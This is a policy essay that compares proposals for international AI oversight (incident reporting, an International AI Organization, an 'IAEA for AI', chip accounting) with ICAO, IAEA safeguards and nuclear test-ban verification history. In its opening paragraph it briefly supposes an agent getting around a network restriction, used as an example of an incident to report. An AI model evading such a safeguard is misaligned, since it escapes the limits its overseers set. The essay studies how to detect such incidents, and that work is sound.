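AI companies have a similar problem. According to Amodei, the Hugging Face break-in was not an isolated case, and a developer that hears of such an incident early can check its own systems for the same weakness. A body with no power to punish could collect reports of AI incidents, as NASA does for aviation. An engineer might report that an agent got around a network restriction, and explain which safeguard failed and how someone noticed. The body would remove the names and share the lesson, but withhold details that would help an attacker until developers had fixed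 the flaw.

Some governments already require incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, obliges frontier developers to file them and has provisions on whistleblowers, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A legal duty is most useful for serious events that a company could not easily hide. A protected reporting scheme would complement it by encouraging people to report near misses that nobody outside the company would otherwise hear about.

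Investigators of AI incidents would also need an equivalent of the flight recorder, such as records of an agent's actions that must be kept and handed over after a serious incident. Governments would have to agree beforehand on who leads an investigation, because an agent may run on computers in one country, attack a company in a second and use a model trained in a third.

Two things would make this harder than in aviation. A pilot who reports a mistake has a personal interest in safe flying, but a company may worry more about its share price, so protecting individual employees might bring in more reports than protecting companies. Investigation also takes money and skill. States score lowest on it in ICAO's audits, at 56.1%, because many lack the laws, staff and funds.

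### An International AI Organization

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similarly structured system for AI. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify state jurisdictions rather than companies or models. To get a certificate, a state would have to adopt the international standards in its law and show that its regulator could enforce them. The plan borrows from ICAO, the UN's shipping agency, and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering.

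The proposal gives an example of what the standards might require. A state would license frontier models trained with more than a set amount of compute (such as 10^24 FLOP), the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centre operators would have to account for every chip they bought and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. Developers would need a licence before training began, so the rules would also cover models that a company never sells. The example compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the EU's AI Act, and Trager and colleagues expect regulators to adjust it as algorithms improve.

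Members would use trade to put pressure on uncertified states. They would refuse to import AI products from those states, or other goods made with the help of such AI, and could also stop exporting advanced chips to them. This plan would tie the sale of chips, one of the most contentious subjects in AI policy, to a safety certificate, whereas the Chicago conference set its commercial disputes aside to agree on safety. In support of the plan, Trager and colleagues cite a study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their intended economic and social effects.

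A stronger version would make enforcing the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Punishing a violator normally takes political effort that each state would prefer to leave to the others. Under this rule, a member that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk its own certificate. But states would find such an agreement harder to accept, and if one large market left, others might follow.

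Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an import restriction on chips alone. States without a certified system of frontier regulation could not import advanced chips. Customs officers can detect chips more easily than they can determine which model was used to design a car, and only one to three companies operate at many steps of the chip supply chain. But the restriction would have little effect on a country that makes its own chips, and Belfield says the case for it would be much weaker if frontier training no longer needed so much compute.

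The IAIO would also be less intrusive than nuclear inspection, since domestic regulators would deal with the companies and foreign officials would not need to inspect them. A small state without a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies. Some secrets could still leak when experts set the standards. If a developer found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, the compute threshold for a licence should fall, but a state that explained why would reveal the discovery. The state could recommend the lower threshold without an explanation, but other states would then have less reason to accept it.

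### A state that fails its audit

Suppose a country called Norland has one frontier developer and several large data centres, and has passed all the required laws. The IAIO's auditors find that its regulator employs six engineers, who have never compared the data centres' declarations with chipmakers' sales records. According to those records, Norland bought 40,000 advanced chips, but the data centres have declared 31,000, and the regulator does not know where the other 9,000 are.

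If the IAIO worked like ICAO, it would record the failure and ask for a plan to correct it. Norland could hire more engineers or let the IAIO check the data centres itself. If Norland did neither and the IAIO withdrew Norland's certificate, the members' own trade laws would apply. Norland's developer could no longer sell to members, and chipmakers in member states would stop deliveries. A Norland carmaker that used the developer's model in its designs could no longer export those cars to members, so it would have a reason to press the government for a better regulator.

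Whether that is enough depends on how much the members buy. Suppose weak oversight is worth $1 billion a year to Norland because its developer can work faster, and sales to members are worth $5 billion a year. Norland then gains from weak oversight only if the chance of losing the certificate is below 20%. If members bought only $0.5 billion a year, Norland would gain from weak oversight even if it were certain to lose the certificate. The scheme therefore needs some large markets among its members from the beginning.

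The 9,000 missing chips would keep working throughout. Thailand took more than two years to satisfy ICAO, while a training run takes months, so the model could be finished before a government gave in to the pressure. Members could shorten the delay by suspending chip deliveries as soon as auditors found a large discrepancy, but they would risk punishing a state for a clerical error.

Norland might also reply that the missing chips belonged to its armed forces. The IAIO would cover only civilian AI, just as the Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it studied. The rules for these areas are often unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether any exist. An auditor would likewise have difficulty telling whether the missing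 chips were really in military use.

### Does AI resemble aviation closely enough?

An airline that ignores the common rules may lose the right to land abroad, and with it most of the value of a long-haul aircraft. An AI developer may gain by departing from the rules, because skipping a slow safety test can let it release its model before its rivals. It is also harder to shut out of foreign markets, since customers can reach a model over the internet, and an import ban is very hard to enforce once the developer lets people download the model. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods.

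Defenders of the model reply that AI companies also gain from common rules. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that certified systems enter foreign markets more easily and that their makers avoid paying for similar checks in every country. This requires countries to trust one another's certificates, but the accreditation networks that vouch for certifying bodies do not yet cover AI properly. Trager and colleagues add that firms under strict rules want their competitors to face the same ones, and that one disaster could turn the public against the whole industry, as accidents did with nuclear power. These are good reasons for a company that sells in many countries, but they count for less with a developer or government that expects a decisive advantage from being first to automate AI research.

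Plane crashes are also easier to detect than most AI failures. Investigators usually have wreckage and recordings to work with, whereas a model could write a flaw into software that nobody discovers for years. The FAA left much of the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and other countries largely accepted the FAA's approval. Regulators grounded the aircraft only after two had crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI regulators may have to rely on developers even more, because most of the expertise is in the companies, and they might not get such a clear warning when that reliance fails. Incident reports and outside evaluators would bring some failures to light sooner, but only those that someone notices.

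AI also differs from aviation in lacking agreed measures of safety. Aviation authorities can count accidents per million flights, while the AI safety institutes' first joint test gave different scores for the same model. However, ICAO's auditors assess a country's regulator rather than the safety of its aircraft. They check whether the regulator has legal powers, trained staff and a record of getting problems fixed. Auditors could check the same things in an AI regulator now, including whether it can examine a model before release and whether it has ever made a company change one. Such an audit would identify a regulator that exists mainly on paper, but it would not show whether the regulator's tests were good enough. ICAO's auditors can judge that better in aviation because they have 19 annexes of agreed standards to use.

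The distribution of power may be the hardest part. Thailand needed access to foreign markets more than those markets needed Thai airlines. If the United States failed an AI audit, or never applied for one, members would have to give up American models and the products made with them, which might hurt their own economies more than the American one. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the leading AI states to give them a reason to join, and starting with a smaller group if a global agreement takes too long. Neither proposal helps much while the US government rejects global AI governance altogether.

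The parts of the aviation system that need no trade ban are easier to copy. A group of states could agree on a few standards, tell one another where they depart from them, and let auditors from other members examine their regulators, well before deciding how to respond to a state that fails to meet them. ICAO followed a similar order, but took 52 years to begin auditing all its members. Trager and colleagues wanted states to agree on the structure of an AI regime within six months of a summit, but three years after Britain's AI summit, no such organisation exists.

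## Inspection: the International Atomic Energy Agency

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) go into nuclear plants, measure the nuclear material and compare their measurements with what the government has declared, whereas ICAO's auditors assess aviation authorities. The agency is based in Vienna and has about 180 member states.

### The agency and the treaty

President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, and it was founded in 1957. Its task was to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy while ensuring that its help did not serve military purposes. At first it could inspect only the plants and material that a state had agreed to open, often because the supplier insisted on inspection.

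Most of the inspectors' present rights come from a separate agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The treaty lets the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. These five must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and get help doing so. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. A member can leave at three months' notice.

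The treaty creates the commitment, and the agency checks that states keep it. The treaty does not require the five nuclear powers to accept inspections, but all of them let inspectors into some civilian plants.

### From a declaration to the Security Council

The agency calls its system of checks "safeguards". A state first declares its nuclear material and the design of the plants that hold it. The plant operators then keep accounts of the material. The stock at the start of a period, plus what arrives and minus what leaves, should equal the stock at the end. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for".

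Inspectors visit to check the accounts. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples for laboratory analysis. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container. As long as the seals and cameras stay in place and working, the inspectors have what they call continuity of knowledge and do not have to measure everything again.

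Each year the agency draws a conclusion about each state. If it finds a serious problem, the director general reports to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22 for two years. The Board can find a state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The strongest penalties the agency itself can impose are withdrawing its assistance and suspending a state's membership rights.

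### How much material, and how soon

To judge how much missing material would matter, the agency uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount that it cannot rule out being enough for a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. These figures allow for losses in manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and some critics consider the thresholds too high.

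The agency also has timeliness goals, which depend on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The traditional goal is to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

Accounts alone cannot always meet these goals. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about what Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate, and measures it with an uncertainty of 1%. The error in the yearly account would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so a loss of 8 kg would be too small to detect.

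Theft is harder to detect if the inspectors also want to avoid false accusations. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation, keeping the chance of a false alarm at 5% means raising the alarm only when the shortfall exceeds about 132 kg. A thief would then have to take about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, before the inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing. Monthly accounts help, because 1% of a month's plutonium is less than 7 kg, but someone who took a little each month could still stay within the margin of error.

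This is why inspectors need surveillance as well as accounting. Footage showing that nobody entered a storage area is useful evidence even if the scales are slightly inaccurate.

### Iraq and the undeclared programme

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and during the 1980s its declared material passed regular inspections. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of the programme was at Tuwaitha, which inspectors had visited for years, but it was in buildings outside their routine access.

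Inspectors could learn almost nothing about undeclared nuclear work from a state's accounts, because a state can keep accurate records for one building and omit the building next door. In 1997 the agency's Board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors broader rights. States that accept it also declare activities such as uranium mining, centrifuge manufacturing and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles that reveal past work. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but a state that wants to hide something can decline to join, or can stop applying the protocol, as Iran did in 2021.

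### North Korea's breach and withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. It declared that it had separated only about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single operation. Within months, the inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. The agency asked to see two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste, North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the Board reported it to the Security Council.

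The Security Council urged North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium plants from 1994 until late 2002, when it collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after that test, and they have not made North Korea disarm.

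### Iran, twice before the Security Council

An exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed secret nuclear work in Iran in 2002. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported the country to the Security Council in February 2006, as the Iranian American advocacy group NIAC recounts in *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*. The Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the exposure.

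The sanctions grew, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive inspections in exchange for relief. Wasil and colleagues note that, according to IAEA reports, Iran was still complying when the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran then gradually abandoned the limits. Inspectors could confirm that Iran was keeping its promises, but they could not make the United States stay in the deal.

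On 12 June 2025, the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. According to a Persian text of the agency's latest report on the Iranian news site Tabnak, Iran suspended cooperation by law in July, signed an agreement in Cairo in September on how inspections could resume, and declared that agreement void in November.

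A new war began in February 2026. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight states abstaining. Reporting Iran required a separate resolution, which the Board passed 15 months after it found Iran non-compliant, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The referral was largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

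In his report of 13 November, director general Rafael Grossi wrote that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's enriched uranium more than a year earlier. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that his inspectors, who used to visit Iranian facilities almost daily, could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material. About 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains one significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, so the highly enriched stock amounts to roughly ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect diversion of such material within a month, but at the time of the report it had been unable to check for 17 months.

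Without access, inspectors could not establish whether Iran had diverted the material, so Grossi could not conclude that Iran had kept it in peaceful use.

The agency has also been unable to inspect a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing started. They still do not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The only facility they had recently been able to visit was the Bushehr power plant, in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

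Grossi proposed that inspectors return gradually. At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). A few days earlier, an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

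### When inspectors fail and when governments do

The cases combine two kinds of failure, and they call for different remedies.

| Case | What the agency detected | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, before 1991 | Missed the secret programme | Gave inspectors wider access only after a war over Kuwait |
| North Korea, 1992–2006 | Found the false declaration within months | Negotiated a freeze, but did not prevent a weapon |
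| Iran, 2002–2018 | Missed early secret work, then verified the 2015 limits | Imposed sanctions, made a deal, and then the United States left it |
| Iran, since June 2025 | Cannot see most of the material | Bombed the sites and disagree in the Security Council |

Better access and instruments can reduce failures to detect violations, as the Additional Protocol did after Iraq. They would not have helped much with North Korea, where the agency knew early that something was wrong but governments could not agree on a penalty strong enough to work. An AI inspectorate that reported to the Security Council would have the same weakness, and the problem would be worse if it had to report on the United States or China, since each could veto any action against itself.

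States could rely less on punishment if they made breaches harder to commit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) counts measures such as chip licences as enforcement in advance, comparable to tax that an employer withholds from wages. The NPT similarly restricts exports of nuclear material to uninspected plants. This slows a state that depends on imports, but a state with its own supply can often continue.

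The latest Iranian case shows more clearly than the earlier ones that a government has a reason to keep inspectors out if it expects to be bombed after a bad report. Mint points out that Israel attacked in June 2025, a day after the Board's finding, and that the war of 2026 started a day after the agency reported renewed activity near bombed sites. The timing does not prove that the findings caused the attacks, but Iran accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover.

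AI could have the same problem. Hatz describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and others for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to attack the infrastructure it needs. If states adopted that strategy, an inspector's list of data centres could also serve as a list of targets. The list would reveal more about smaller or hidden data centres than about the largest ones, which are visible anyway.

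Judging the agency by its famous failures also makes it look worse than it is. Most states under inspection have never been found non-compliant. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances, cost and domestic politics explain part of the difference, and nobody can say exactly how much is due to inspection.

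South Africa shows how inspectors can help a state convince others that it has disarmed. It built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, joined the NPT in 1991 and revealed the programme in 1993. Inspectors checked its production records, visited former weapons sites and found no sign that it had kept any material back. A government that had stopped a secret AI project might also want inspectors to verify that it had done so.

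### The case for an "IAEA for AI"

OpenAI's leaders, the UN Secretary-General and others proposed such an authority in 2023. Belfield developed the idea into a proposal for an International AI Agency, which would write safety standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help more countries benefit from frontier AI. The agency would check projects directly, whereas the organisation that Trager and colleagues proposed would mainly certify national regulatory systems.

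Belfield wants to build the AI agency in stages. The existing safety institutes would test new models and agree on common methods, and governments would turn those methods into standards. The first checks would be simple, such as whether a company has published the safety policy it promised. Later, inspectors might visit the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering. Like the NPT, the chip restriction described in the previous section would give states a reason to accept the agency's checks.

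Belfield answers three criticisms of the comparison. The first is that governments agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957 but do not agree about the danger of AI. He replies that the leading states already recognise that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that evaluations will supply better evidence. The evidence has grown since he wrote in 2024, above all with the Hugging Face break-in. But the Security Council debate of September 2026 suggests that better evidence may not be enough to get the American and Chinese governments to agree.

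The nuclear history also suggests that a shared interest in a particular rule matters more than agreement on danger. Hatz summarises an argument by Benjamin Boudreaux and others that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. An AI agreement might likewise start with something both leading states want to keep from others, such as models that help terrorists make biological weapons, though this would not limit the race between the two states.

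Another criticism is that AI is intangible software, which inspectors cannot weigh or lock away. Belfield accepts this for a finished model but not for its training, which needs very expensive equipment and a lot of electricity. If the trend continued, he wrote, a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 did, and its data centre would draw 5 gigawatts. Such a project would be hard to hide, but this argument applies only as long as dangerous models need training runs of this kind.

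The last criticism is that the IAEA has already failed. Belfield answers that most assessments regard it as remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for non-compliance. That is fair to its inspectors, who have had much better tools since 1997. It is less convincing for the system as a whole, which also depends on the Security Council, and Belfield was writing before Iran shut the inspectors out.

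Hatz found two further objections in the literature: AI develops faster than international institutions respond, and private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. The role of private companies seems manageable, because IAEA inspectors already work in privately owned power plants with the host state's consent. Speed is a more serious problem, because the agency needed six years after the discovery in Iraq to get its new protocol, and AI developers could release several generations of models in that time.

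### Is the nuclear comparison still useful?

Most of the works in Hatz's review that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, and many argue against copying any single institution. But she thinks critics who list the differences miss much of the comparison's value. Researchers also use nuclear history to describe rivalry more precisely, to learn what to avoid, and to show that governments have taken radical ideas seriously before.

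The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear activities, is an example of what to avoid. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Chinese officials could see an AI agency in the same way if the United States and its allies designed it and controlled the chips. Belfield expects his agency would more likely consist of American allies without China. He argues that his chip agreement would at least offer excluded countries a way to regain access, which current export controls do not.

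The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together, despite the Cold War, and then pressed other countries to join. An AI agency without China would lack that cooperation between rivals. The treaty also left the two superpowers' own weapons outside its inspections, whereas the United States and China are the countries that most need inspecting for frontier AI. A limit that bound them would be more like the treaties under which the superpowers inspected each other's missiles.

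### Lessons from other inspectorates

Wasil and colleagues compared the IAEA with four other arrangements for controlling dangerous technology. Their clearest contrast is with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff, which defectors began to reveal in 1989. States discussed adding inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that a state could still hide work at undeclared sites, and American drug companies feared for their trade secrets, objections that AI companies could also raise.

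The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 grants stronger formal inspection powers than the IAEA has. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice, and the accused state has no right to refuse. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years, partly because a mistaken accusation would embarrass the accuser and invite an accusation in return. Inspectors established that Syria continued to use chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, but Russia protected Syria in the Security Council, and the main penalty from the convention's members was to suspend some of Syria's rights in 2021.

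New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, shows that two rivals can inspect each other without a large organisation. Such an arrangement can also end quickly. Russia stopped allowing inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both states said they would keep to the limits, but neither could properly check the other any more. The treaty expired in February 2026.

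Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement will probably need strong verification, technical staff who can keep up with the field, and benefits that make membership worthwhile. They also recommend giving the leading AI powers a special role. Their five cases support the need for strong verification well, since the agreement without inspectors failed badly. The cases provide less evidence about enforcement, because even the arrangements with inspectors depended on powerful states that could block a response or leave.

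### Fissile material and AI chips

Belfield compares AI training with uranium enrichment. Both turn an input that is hard to produce into something potentially dangerous, and both need large facilities. He argues that chips may be easier to control, because many steps in chipmaking have far fewer manufacturers than each type of controlled nuclear equipment, which has between 6 and 59 worldwide. The newest AI chips also make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so inspectors could ignore almost everything the industry makes.

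The table shows where the likeness ends.

| | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Physical trace | Radiation and tell-tale particles | Neither |
| Counting | Measurement error, as at the 8,000 kg plant | Whole units, which inspectors can count exactly |
| Dangerous amount | A fixed yardstick, 8 kg for plutonium | Falls as training methods improve |
| Ageing | Remains usable for a very long time | Loses its value at the frontier within a few years |
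| Product | Each new bomb needs more material | A finished model can be copied almost for free |

Some of these differences favour AI inspectors. If a data centre declares 20,000 chips and has 19,990, inspectors know that exactly ten are missing. Belfield argues that states cannot stockpile chips for long because they age quickly, so a country that lost access would soon fall behind. But hidden chips are harder to find than hidden nuclear material.

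It would also be difficult to define a significant quantity of chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, which comes to about 10^21 operations a month. A training run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, therefore needs roughly 10,000 chips for a month, or 800 for a year. If the compute needed to train to the same level falls tenfold in two years, as estimates cited by Ho and colleagues suggest, 1,000 chips for a month would be enough. The nuclear agency has used the same 8 kg threshold for decades, but chip inspectors would have to lower theirs repeatedly, and each time they would have more sites to watch.

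The difference in the last row of the table is probably the most important. Stealing enough plutonium for one bomb gives a state only one bomb, whereas a state that steals a finished model can run it on many computers and pass it on. Hatz notes that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. An inspectorate that monitored only chips would therefore act too late if a dangerous model had already leaked, so it would also need rules on how companies protect their models.

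### More than an inspectorate

The IAEA also helps countries use nuclear technology, for example to treat cancer, breed hardier crops and find groundwater. It publishes mostly advisory safety standards for reactors and radioactive waste, and sends experts to review plants when a government asks. The safety work aims to prevent accidents, but a country could run its reactors very safely and still divert plutonium to make weapons, which safeguards aim to detect.

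These services give countries without nuclear ambitions a reason to pay for the agency and accept its inspectors. Wasil and colleagues suggest that such services could also help an AI agency recruit, since good technical staff may prefer an organisation with a positive purpose to one that only polices others.

But help can spread the danger along with the benefits. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI agency could reduce this risk by offering access to models that stay on a supervised computer. A country could then use a model to study crop diseases, for example, without being able to copy it or remove its safeguards. If the agency handed over the model file instead, taking it back would be much harder.

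## Verification research before a treaty: the nuclear test ban

American and Soviet scientists began studying how to verify a ban on nuclear tests before their governments had agreed to any ban, whereas the nuclear agency's inspectors check promises that governments have already made. The scientists first met in 1958, and the 1996 test ban treaty uses much of the resulting research.

A ban on test explosions makes new nuclear weapons harder to develop, because designers cannot try them out. In the 1950s, radioactive fallout gave the public a more immediate reason to want a ban. In 1954 an American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew.

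### The 1958 conference of experts

In September 1957 the United States set off Rainier, the first nuclear explosion whose radioactive products all stayed underground. Such a test spreads no fallout, so other countries can detect it only by the shaking it causes, which they could mistake for an earthquake.

Experts from both blocs met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to work out how to police a ban. A joint American, British, French and Canadian team faced delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania, according to Scoville in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains that the Soviets saw the meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

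The experts soon agreed on how to detect tests in the air and the sea. To tell underground tests from earthquakes, they relied on the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground should first move down at some stations. The experts could check this against data from only one underground nuclear explosion, Rainier.

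They also disagreed about how many stations the system needed. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90% of events as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land stations and ten ships, which was supposed to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more.

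Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining 10%. The Soviets expected about 20 such events a year and the Americans about 100. The West wanted an inspection after every suspicious event, whereas the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case and each member to have a veto.

### New data and the "big hole"

Soon after formal negotiations began, the Americans presented new data from tests they had carried out in Nevada in October 1958. They now thought the Geneva system could reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, rather than five. Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions.

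The physicist Albert Latter then calculated that a state could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a huge underground cavity, which might weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to break it. The question about motives was fair, but nobody can judge a monitoring system without studying how a state could evade it.

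Most of these fears turned out to be exaggerated. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s there were approximately zero Soviet and Chinese earthquakes a year that seismologists could not tell from a five-kiloton explosion. Muffling a test was possible but difficult. One American project planned a cavity for an explosion of just 0.1 kilotons, and by 1965 it had spent more than its $3.2 million budget without starting to dig. In 1966 the United States muffled a small explosion about seventyfold, but in a cavity that an earlier nuclear test had made.

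The optimists of 1958 had been wrong too, because background noise often hides the first movement of the ground. During the 1960s, too late to help the first negotiations, seismologists found a better method, which compared the waves that travel through the deep Earth with those that spread along its surface. When an earthquake and an explosion produce deep waves of the same size, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times larger.

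### From magnitude to explosive yield

In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground nuclear tests above seismic magnitude 4.75 and nearly all tests elsewhere. Joint research would look for ways to lower the threshold. The Soviets accepted the threshold in March but also wanted both sides to stop smaller tests during the research.

To work out what such a limit allows, seismologists convert magnitude (*m*) into explosive yield in kilotons (*Y*). They use a formula of the form *m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*, and estimate *a* and *b* from explosions of known yield. Richards and Zavales give three versions of this formula.

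| Formula | *a* | *b* | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American estimate around 1960 | 3.9 | 0.67 | 19 kilotons |
| Nevada, published in 1981 | 3.92 | 0.81 | 10.6 kilotons |
| Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, published in 1992 | 4.45 | 0.75 | 2.5 kilotons |

For Semipalatinsk, in today's Kazakhstan, the calculation is (4.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 0.4, and 10 to the power of 0.4 is about 2.5. The same magnitude therefore meant an explosion about four times as large in Nevada as at Semipalatinsk. The rock around a bomb affects how much of its energy turns into seismic waves, and the rock those waves travel through affects how much they weaken. A limit set at the same magnitude for both countries would have been much stricter for the Soviets, and neither government knew this when they discussed it.

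### The treaty of 1963

The talks narrowed to the number of inspections on Soviet territory. The United States had asked for about 20 a year. By early 1963 it was asking for seven and Khrushchev was offering three, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and no seismologist had derived either one. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work.

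That summer the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The treaty has no verification provisions, because each side could rely on national technical means, its own ways of monitoring the other from outside. The ban greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

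The failed talks led to a lot of research. In 1959 an American panel recommended spending about $18 million a year on seismology, up from about $0.7 million, and the government provided the money. Through the resulting programme, Project Vela, the United States set up a worldwide network of about 125 stations with identical instruments. By the late 1960s, monitoring was as good as the United States had wanted in 1963.

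### The Group of Scientific Experts

After a meeting of seismologists in Geneva in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created one, the Group of Scientific Experts, to design an international system for exchanging seismic data. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by one of the group's Italian participants, describes early members from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral countries. A Chinese expert had joined by 1986.

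The group planned for two levels of data. Every station would routinely report a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and would send the full recording only if another country asked about a particular event. This suited the technology of the 1970s, when the group sent its bulletins by telex. It also limited how much detailed data states handed over.

The group then tried the system out in three worldwide trials:

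- In 1984 the stations exchanged only the short measurements, mostly over the network that weather services use.
- In 1991 they also exchanged full recordings by high-speed links. Centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, near Washington, analysed the data.
- From 1995 to 2000 the group and its successors ran a prototype of a single international data centre, with plans for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations.

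The trials used mainly natural earthquakes, which happen every day, so the experts could test the system without a nuclear explosion. They also kept working through long periods when governments were not negotiating, including the break in talks on a full test ban from 1980 to January 1994. When talks resumed, the experts had most of a verification system ready to propose, at least for seismic monitoring. NORSAR (1996), a Norwegian seismological institute, gives the group much of the credit for making seismic monitoring the most developed monitoring method.

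### Measuring each other's explosions

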